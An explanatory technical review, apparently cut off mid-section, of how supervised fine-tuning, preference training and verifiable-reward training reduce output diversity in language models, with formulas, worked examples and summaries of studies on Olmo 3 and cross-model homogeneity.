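# How preference and rejection feedback affect diversity and mode collapse in post-trained language models

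## What are rejection feedback, mode collapse and hallucination, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it first on example answers and then on judgements of answers made by people, other models or checking programs.

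Some of those judgements are negative. Negative feedback is any training signal that lowers the probability of a particular answer. Developers might use it to reduce hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, by rejecting those statements. But rejections might also worsen mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the many acceptable answers. Whether developers can reduce hallucination without causing mode collapse is an open question, and stating it precisely requires defining what counts as a rejection and how to detect a loss of variety.

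### One prompt through post-training

Given the prompt "Name a city worth visiting," a base model may answer with a city or continue with more quiz questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and raise the probability of each example, token by token. If the example is "Lisbon", "Lisbon" becomes more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, "Kyoto" becomes slightly less likely, even though nobody has judged it.

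Next, the model writes two answers, say "Lisbon, for the hills and the river" and "Any big city is fine", and a labeller prefers the Lisbon one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. The fitting usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. Under this assumption, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's, and rises with that difference.

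The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. Training is on-policy when it uses answers the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from another source or an earlier model. In RLHF, a rejected answer acts indirectly: it lowers the scores of similar answers, and the language model later moves away from whatever scores badly. Developers also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it was after SFT. This KL penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(current probability / reference probability) over the current model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model within the range where the reward model is accurate and also preserves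 variety, though the second claim is disputed.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of that paper, drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same for the reference model. ρ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so it is positive if training has made y more likely than it is under the reference model. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between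 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the pairs in the dataset. A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large when the rejected answer has a higher ρ than the chosen one, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's ρ rises above the rejected one's.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the probability of the chosen answer but cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth of its starting value. The loss falls to about 0.62, even though the model is now less likely to give the answer that the labeller preferred. Researchers call this fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

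No program can mark "Lisbon" right or wrong as a city worth visiting. It can mark an answer to "Which country is Lisbon in?", and that is the setting of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual scheme, in which a correct answer earns a reward of +1 and an incorrect one −1. A plain policy-gradient update, the simplest form of reinforcement learning for this purpose, is

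$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where η is the step size, r(x, y) the reward, and ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) the direction in which to move the weights so that answer y becomes more likely. If the model writes "Portugal", the update moves the weights in that direction. If it writes "Spain", the minus sign reverses the step. Here the rejected answer acts directly, with no winner beside it.

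The common algorithms shift the rewards so that they average zero over a batch. Suppose right answers get +1 and wrong answers get −1. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is +0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 for each right answer and −1.5 for each wrong one. The penalty for each wrong answer is larger when fewer answers in the batch are wrong.

Many current models go through all of these stages. Olmo 3, an open model family, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR (*Olmo 3*, 2025), and its developers release checkpoints from every stage.

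### Worse, bad and false

A "rejected" answer in a preference pair is only one that was judged worse than the other answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. For example, a pair in which Lisbon beats Kyoto and a pair in which Lisbon beats Atlantis enter the DPO loss in the same form, and training pushes Kyoto down just as it does Atlantis.

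A rejected answer may never have been judged worse than the chosen one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 developers built 125,000 of their DPO pairs by taking the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, and the rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model in the same family. The rejected answers were labelled that way because they came from the weaker model, and many of them may be true.

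A thumbs-down rates a single answer as bad in absolute terms, but doesn't record why. The answer may have been false, rude or too long, or the user may have disliked it as a matter of personal taste.

Among types of rejection feedback, a "wrong" mark in RLVR comes closest to meaning "false", which is the signal one would want for reducing hallucination, but it still tracks falsehood only loosely. Every token in an answer receives the same reward, so if a response has nine true sentences and a wrong conclusion, the true sentences become less likely along with the conclusion. A response can also fail a check without making a false statement. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted empty and truncated responses as unsuccessful outputs in its evaluation of hosted models.

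That work also points out a gap in positive feedback. A right-or-wrong reward depends on the total probability of correct answers, but not on how that probability is divided among them. If the task were "Name a city in Portugal", a model that always wrote "Lisbon" would earn the same reward as one that also offered Porto, Braga and Faro.

### What counts as mode collapse

In its strict sense, mode collapse means that a model cannot produce some valid outputs. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of generative models, some of which produced only a few of the kinds of output in their training data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) applies the term to language models, whose outputs are strings of text, and calls the opposite property breadth.

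Language models rarely collapse in that sense, because the softmax function, the last step of the network, turns scores into probabilities and generally gives every token a probability above zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines collapse as training that concentrates correct answers in a much smaller effective set of distinct kinds, at the expense of kinds that previously had a non-negligible share. The definition covers only correct answers so that it doesn't count a model as collapsed when its output narrows because it has learned to move probability from wrong answers to right ones.

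Suppose a model gives Lisbon, Kyoto, Rome and Lima a 25% probability each before training, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% after. All four answers are still possible, so this is not collapse under the strict definition, but a user who asks ten times will probably see only Lisbon.

Variety can also be measured within a prompt, across prompts or across models. Within a prompt, it is how much repeated answers to the same request differ. Across prompts, it is how much answers to different requests differ. A model that always recommends Lisbon and always tells the same joke about a parrot has no variety within either prompt but plenty between them. Another model might offer many cities and many jokes, all in the same tone. Variety across models is how much different models' answers differ. If twenty models each recommend only one city, their users as a group could see anywhere from one city to twenty,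 depending on how many models recommend the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports both repetition within a model and homogeneity between models, though the strength of that evidence has since been disputed.

### Measuring variety

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that scoring answers one at a time cannot detect collapse. Each "Lisbon" is a good answer on its own, so one has to sample many answers and measure them as a set.

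The basic quantity is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answers of kind $i$. It is zero when all answers are alike and largest when all kinds are equally common. With the natural logarithm, $e^H$ gives the effective number of kinds, which is 4 for the four cities at a quarter each and about 1.18 for the 97–1–1–1 split.

The result depends on what one counts as a kind. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but the effective number of comparisons was 6.23 because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. This figure should be reported with each comparison's share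 of responses, because an effective number near two can come from two equally common answers or, as here, from one dominant answer and many rare ones.

Plain entropy also does not distinguish a model that finds many correct strategies from one that makes many different mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out. A common score for generated writing, the entropy of word frequencies within each text, does not measure variety between texts. *Open CDLM* (2026) tested this score on a set made of one text repeated 512 times. The set scored 4.419, higher than the 4.275 of a varied control set, and it also had better perplexity, which measures how poorly a judge model predicts the text.

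A cruder approach is to count distinct word sequences, or n-grams. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count those of one to five words and divide by the number expected from random drawing, because longer texts repeat more words whatever their content. To measure diversity of meaning as well as wording, they use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The mean distance between all pairs of embeddings is near 0 if the answers all mean the same thing and near 1 if they are unrelated.

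The Vendi score turns those similarities into an effective number of answers. The similarities between every pair of answers form a square table, which is divided by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of the resulting table sum to one and serve as the shares p_i in the entropy formula, and the score is the exponential of that entropy. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen with no similarity to each other score 16. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 answers.

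Measures of wording and of meaning can disagree completely about the same set. Compare:

| Answers | Distinct words | Distinct cities |
|---|---|---|
| Visit Lisbon. / Visit Kyoto. / Visit Lima. / Visit Rome. | 5 of 8 | 4 |
| See Lisbon. / Try Portugal's capital. / Consider Lisboa. / Visit the Tagus estuary's largest city. | 13 of 13 | 1 |

The second set is more varied by word count, yet it contains only one recommendation. The same happens in real models. When Karouzos and colleagues followed the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on creative-writing prompts, the word-sequence score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 after post-training, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike even though their language became more varied. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in mathematics between the wording of a solution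 and its approach.

Embedding distances also need a baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so their embeddings are fairly close even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas on the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of those different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The base model is also an imperfect baseline. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) found that models from several open families produce text with lower entropy than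 their training data, given the same preceding context.

Where a program can check answers, researchers mostly report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing only k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

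The fraction is the proportion of all possible groups of k answers, out of the n, that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, the fraction for k = 1 is 8/10, so pass@1 is 0.20. For k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The final score is the average over problems. Zhu and colleagues interpret pass@1 as reliability in a single attempt, and pass@k at large k as a sign of how widely the model explores.

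That second reading needs some caution, because a model that gives one correct solution every time scores a perfect 1 at every k. Variety raises pass@k only on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong, and there any variety that includes a correct answer raises it. Variety among correct answers has to be measured on those answers alone. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance over all 16 answers to a prompt and again over only the correct ones, and attribute the difference to variety in the errors. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) avoids embeddings by counting distinct complete solutions to puzzles whose full set of solutions is known in advance. Such measures fail when there are too few correct answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, Claude Opus 5 refused all 1,024 requests at one level of the Python tasks, which left no correct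 answers to compare.

### Hallucination, and the safest possible model

Definitions of hallucination vary. Kalavasis and colleagues define it as plausible but false text of unclear origin, such as the statement that Barack Obama was born on January 1, 1958. They exclude arithmetic errors and errors that the model copied from its training data. In their mathematical model, every training example is valid, so there are no errors to copy, and a hallucination is any string outside the valid set. Others judge an answer against a document. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in the study of InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model from OpenAI, hallucination meant adding information absent from the supplied text. By that standard, a true statement can be a hallucination if the source does not contain it.

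Under definitions of hallucination based on falsehood, a model can have a hallucination rate of zero and still be useless. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a model whose only output is the true sentence "I am a language model". A model that answered every question about travel with "Lisbon is in Portugal" would also never hallucinate. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. If training teaches a model to fall back on a few safe answers, its error rate falls, but that rate doesn't measure how many true answers the model stopped giving along with the false ones.

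The same paper proves that, in an idealised setting, a learner that sees only valid examples cannot in most cases achieve both breadth and freedom from hallucination, while one that also sees labelled invalid examples can. It suggests that post-training feedback could serve as those labelled examples. But the proof assumes that the labels mean "false" and that the learner can use them exactly. Most rejections in post-training mean "worse than the other answer", and each one adjusts shared weights, which also shifts the probability of answers that nobody judged. When training makes "Spain" less likely, the lost probability may go to the many other true things the model could say, or to whatever it was already most likely to say.

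## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and at which stage?

Users noticed the loss of variety before researchers measured it. In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's models found that the versions trained to follow instructions kept returning to the same outputs. When asked for a random number, for example, these models favoured a few numbers much more strongly than the base models did. People suspected RLHF, and an accident at OpenAI seemed to support them. Researchers there had trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. But others replied that the effect was stronger in a supervised model than in an RLHF one. These informal tests did not settle which stage was responsible.

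*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF and found that RLHF reduced variety both within a prompt and across prompts, according to Karouzos and colleagues' review of earlier work. Later studies in the same review disagree about which stage caused the loss. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed it to the reward step in creative tasks, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) to DPO in storytelling, and Dang and colleagues (2025) to SFT in reasoning. None of them investigated whether the composition of the training data mattered more than the method.

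### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all descended from one base model. The Think versions went through SFT on step-by-step reasoning, then DPO, then RLVR. The Instruct versions went through the same stages, but on different data and without the written-out reasoning. Six RL-Zero versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

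The tests covered 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers, deleted any written-out reasoning and used the mean embedding distance between the final answers to measure how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

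| Versions | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full pipelines lose about two thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss occurs at SFT, before training uses any rejected answers, so rejections cannot have caused that loss. In Instruct, a good part of the loss occurs at DPO, which introduces rejected answers. But DPO also trains the model toward the chosen answers, so the 23-point loss does not measure the effect of rejection alone.

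The mean distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effectively distinct answers out of 16 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ended at 1.3, so the 16 answers had nearly the same meaning. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. The base model would probably have looked even more varied at 1.0, the temperature its developers recommend.

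The base model's 16 stories counted as 6.9 effective stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. But a language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The post-trained models are therefore better for someone who wants one story, but perhaps not for someone collecting ideas for an anthology.

Think lost the most variety on questions where a single answer is least appropriate or most risky. It lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, which includes contested questions of value, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers gave worse results than taking one answer, for every model tested. When a model's most common answer is the misconception, reducing variety makes it give that wrong answer more consistently.

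The RL-Zero models, trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT or DPO, kept most of the base model's variety, but much of its behaviour also stayed the same. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. The amount of variety kept also seems to depend on the kind of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

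### Training data or training method

DPO reduced variety by different amounts in Think and Instruct, removing 23 points from one and 4 from the other. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, it slightly increased variety. RLVR's effect also differed between the two, raising Think's average variety and lowering Instruct's. On GSM8K alone, Instruct's loss from RLVR equaled 37% of the base model's variety.

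Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data instead. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT drew on a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. A model trained on answers from only two sources learns to reproduce their habits, which could carry over to almost any prompt. That would fit the pattern in Think, where variety fell on all 15 tasks, including those unlike the training prompts.

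Instruct's training gives this explanation some support but also complicates it. Its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Variety therefore fell to 38% of the base model's in the first round and rose to 62% in the second, which the table shows as a net loss of 38%. The second round used broader data, and the gain shows that SFT can increase a model's variety as well as reduce it. But that round also dropped the written-out reasoning and added examples of calling external software, and retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own, so the gain may not come from the broader data.

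The difference at DPO is also hard to attribute. Instruct had about 260,000 preference pairs to Think's 200,000, and its pairs included longer conversations and comparisons judged by GPT models. Think also had much less variety left to lose by then. The comparison shows that the stage where variety disappears changes along with the data, but it does not establish that the data cause the change, which is why the researchers use the word "co-varies". A cleaner test would take one checkpoint, keep the number and type of examples fixed, and change only how many teachers wrote them. The researchers leave such direct tests to future work.

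Another possible explanation is that writing out a chain of reasoning makes the final answers more alike. To test this, the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a set of programming problems, but variety barely changed. Only stories became somewhat more varied. The loss of variety is therefore mostly in the models' weights.

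Results on stories suggest that models don't just repeat whatever was common in their training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. More than half of the stories featured a lighthouse. But in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (under 4%) contained any of the 11 words, and the words weren't common enough in the pretraining data to explain the pattern either. Some part of training must amplify a minority pattern until it dominates. The paper speculates, without testing the idea, that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content and settle on what remains.

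### Lost errors and lost answers

Losing some of this variety does no harm. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, answering "probably" every time serves users better than answering "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A model that stops making mistakes will also vary less, because its mistakes were part of the variety. The drops in the table could therefore just reflect improved accuracy.

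Suppose the prompt is "Name a city in Portugal", and the base model answers Lisbon, Porto, Braga, Seville and Madrid in equal shares. Training that leaves Lisbon, Porto and Braga removes only wrong answers, while training that leaves only Lisbon also removes two correct ones. To tell these cases apart, Karouzos and colleagues measured distances separately for all answers and for correct answers on six tasks. If the distance for all answers drops by 0.20 and the distance for correct answers drops by 0.15, three quarters of the loss is narrowing among correct answers.

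The share of the lost variety that was among correct answers depends heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests instructions about format that a program can verify, 83.4% of the fall in variety remained when the researchers looked only at correct answers. Many different texts can satisfy a format rule, and the post-trained models used far fewer of them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the fall remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had been in wrong programs. The figure was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks and 38% on MBPP, another set of programming problems.

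The HumanEval figure may understate the loss of variety. Embeddings built for prose can miss differences between programs, so the researchers also compared the programs' syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program fit together. Think's correct programs scored 0.53 on structural distance on HumanEval, while those of the base model and RL-Zero scored 0.89 on MBPP. Because the problems are different, these scores can't show how large the loss was, but they suggest that Think had settled on fewer ways of building a correct program than the prose-based measure implies.

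The narrowing reduces the benefit of drawing several answers and picking the best. Think solved 87.7% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. A similar pattern appears when the final answer is chosen by majority vote among 16 samples. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero version trained on mathematics both scored about 49% on a single attempt. Voting added 15% for RL-Zero and 7% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to RL-Zero's correct solutions, which were twice as varied. That explanation is doubtful, because correct solutions to an algebra problem all give the same final answer, however different their methods. Voting helps when a model's right answers agree and its wrong ones differ from each other, so the larger gain probably has more to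 do with the models' errors than with the variety of their correct solutions.

There is also evidence that post-training can increase useful variety. Shypula and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), adjusted diversity for quality. According to Karouzos and colleagues, preference-tuned models retained more diversity among high-quality outputs, even where their raw diversity was lower. This is compatible with narrowing among correct answers. For example, a base model might give 16 answers, of which four are good and all four differ, while a post-trained model gives 16 good answers of six kinds. The post-trained model repeats itself more, but its user sees six good ideas instead of four. Drawing more samples can reverse the comparison. If the base model keeps producing new good answers at the same rate, 16 more samples would bring it to eight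 kinds.

### Sameness between models

*Artificial Hivemind* reported that different models give similar answers, which makes repetition within each model matter more. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 leading models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's own answers had a mean embedding similarity above 0.8. The mean similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise the same phone case. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising for models from the same family.

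Schaeffer and colleagues also raise a difficulty with the count of models in *Artificial Hivemind*. The study pooled all 1,250 answers to a request, selected the 50 most alike and found that they came from about eight models on average. The 50 would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Eight is closer to the result for distinct styles, but we can't say whether it is high without knowing the equivalent figure for 25 truly varied writers.

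The larger gap in *Artificial Hivemind* is the lack of a human baseline. Most models compare time to a river, but human writers have done so since Heraclitus, and the study didn't ask people for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models. *Artificial Hivemind* also leaves open whether the sameness comes from pretraining data, post-training or models learning from each other's output.

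In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took their human baseline from an online forum where amateurs write stories to a shared prompt. They chose 44 prompts and, for each, used stories of 200 to 300 words posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers were unlikely to have copied each other. Ten models wrote stories to the same prompts. A judge then compared two stories with a reference story and decided which was closer to it in plot and theme.

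In a small test, human judges read a story by one model and chose which of two other stories, one by a different model and one by a person, was closer to it. They chose the model's story 91.1% of the time. An automatic method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases was then used to repeat the comparison on a large scale. When the reference story was by a model, the method rated the human story closer only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time. When the reference was by a person, it rated another person's story closer than a model's in 30.8% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. People's stories were often closer to a model's than to each other's, as if the models were writing near the middle of the range that human stories cover.

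Stories by the same model were closer still, with most models scoring between 80% and 90% on this measure. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, since two stories from one model share an author and two forum stories do not. The comparison between different models avoids this problem and also found the models' stories more alike than the forum stories. The study also included the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct. The SFT checkpoint had the lowest same-model similarity of all ten models, at 62.6%, which is consistent with the finding that Instruct still has variety to lose after SFT. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it could not write coherent stories of the required length, so their figures do not show how much variety post-training removed in total.

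Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared models with web search on factual subjects in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, broke the answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then measured the effective number of distinct claims, computed from entropy as in the example of the four cities. The top 40 Google results for a topic averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the web score would have risen with more pages. Wright and colleagues cut down the model samples to make them comparable in completeness, but the web sample was often too incomplete to need cutting.

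The same study found two trends that fit poorly with the idea of steady collapse. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Smaller models also made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so give more similar answers to similar questions. But they did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' variety may be error. A model that gives five different wrong dates for an event scores higher than one that always gives the right date.

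### Same content, different form

The human judges in the story experiment compared plots, and embeddings mostly compare topics. Neither measures whether two answers look alike on the page. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to answers from 18 recent models, covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They scaled each measure as

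$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where D_inter is the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra the distance between two answers from one model, and D_random the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is as distant as a random one.

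N was 0.905 when measured with embeddings, the highest of all 25 measures. It was 0.341 for shared wording, and only 0.115 for how answers open and 0.101 for how they close. This suggests that models say similar things in different words and in recognisably different formats. However, the 0.905 overstates how similar the content is, because D_random relies mostly on answers to different prompts, the same weak baseline as in *Artificial Hivemind*. The plain distances are 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so another model's answer is about 74% further away than a second answer from the same model.

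Embedding similarity also matches only roughly the similarity that readers notice. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and no significant correlation with the form ratings. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.606 with the meaning ratings.

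Among 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model were more alike in newer models on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured by embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured sentence by sentence. Newer models seem to repeat themselves more while differing more from each other in detail. The models also differ in size and design from year to year, so the trend cannot be attributed to post-training.

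This need not contradict the rise in variety that Wright and colleagues found. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways, whereas Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request word for word. A model could give almost the same answer each time it sees the same prompt and still give more varied answers across different wordings.

Qiu and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 and an earlier open pipeline, Tülu 3, through post-training. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so most of the convergence in content came with preference training. Finer measures also showed sentence-level content and wording becoming more alike, but the models grew further apart in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases. The comparison covers only two pipelines, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and similar data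 or judging methods could explain the convergence.

### Getting the variety back by asking

A model may still give an answer it rarely gives by default if a user asks for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with more adventurous instructions, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the instructions seem to have spread answers more evenly over ideas the models already offered. For stories, however, D K and Hatzel found that raising the temperature or telling models what to avoid did little to increase variety.

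In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism, to test whether this damaged their ability to choose the other side when told to. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one reflecting each side. At intervals during training, they checked which side the model chose when asked neutrally and whether it could choose the other when explicitly instructed.

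Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of one pass through the data, even on topics absent from training and even when they had initially leaned the other way. As training continued, they became less able to follow the opposite instruction. For example, a model trained towards individualism increasingly picked the individualist option even when told to put the group first. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and weakening the KL penalty made the second worse. SFT never shows the model a rejected answer, so these effects too can occur without negative feedback.

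The decline came later when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between options. Some could still argue for the opposing side after they had stopped selecting it from a list. Dierking and colleagues stress that the experiment does not describe deployed models, whose training mixes many objectives. Developers would rarely train a model on hundreds of questions that all lean one way. The experiment does establish that the same training can produce both a strong default and a weakened ability to depart from it.

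It also suggests that the models failed mostly because they could no longer tell which of the two options expressed the requested view, not because they recognised that option and declined to choose it. Brief training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default choices mostly unchanged.

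## Why does training on preferences concentrate a model's answers?

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model because the example answers are narrow. It is harder to explain why preference training does so, because it rewards good answers and most open-ended requests have many of them. A model could in principle score well while varying its answers. There are three main explanations for why it usually doesn't: the training objective may favour a narrow model, the raters may favour familiar answers, or training may stop somewhere other than the objective's optimum.

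### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and the second term is the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

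To find the best model with the penalty, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the single best model. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

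Suppose the reference model answers "Name a city worth visiting" with Lisbon 60% of the time and Kyoto 40%. If both answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the split doesn't change at any value of β. If Lisbon's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, Lisbon's probability is multiplied by an extra factor of e², about 7.39. The relative weights are then 4.43 for Lisbon and 0.40 for Kyoto, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. The table shows the effect of the same 0.1 difference in reward at other values of β.

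| β | Lisbon's share if Lisbon scores 0.1 higher | Kyoto's share if Kyoto scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

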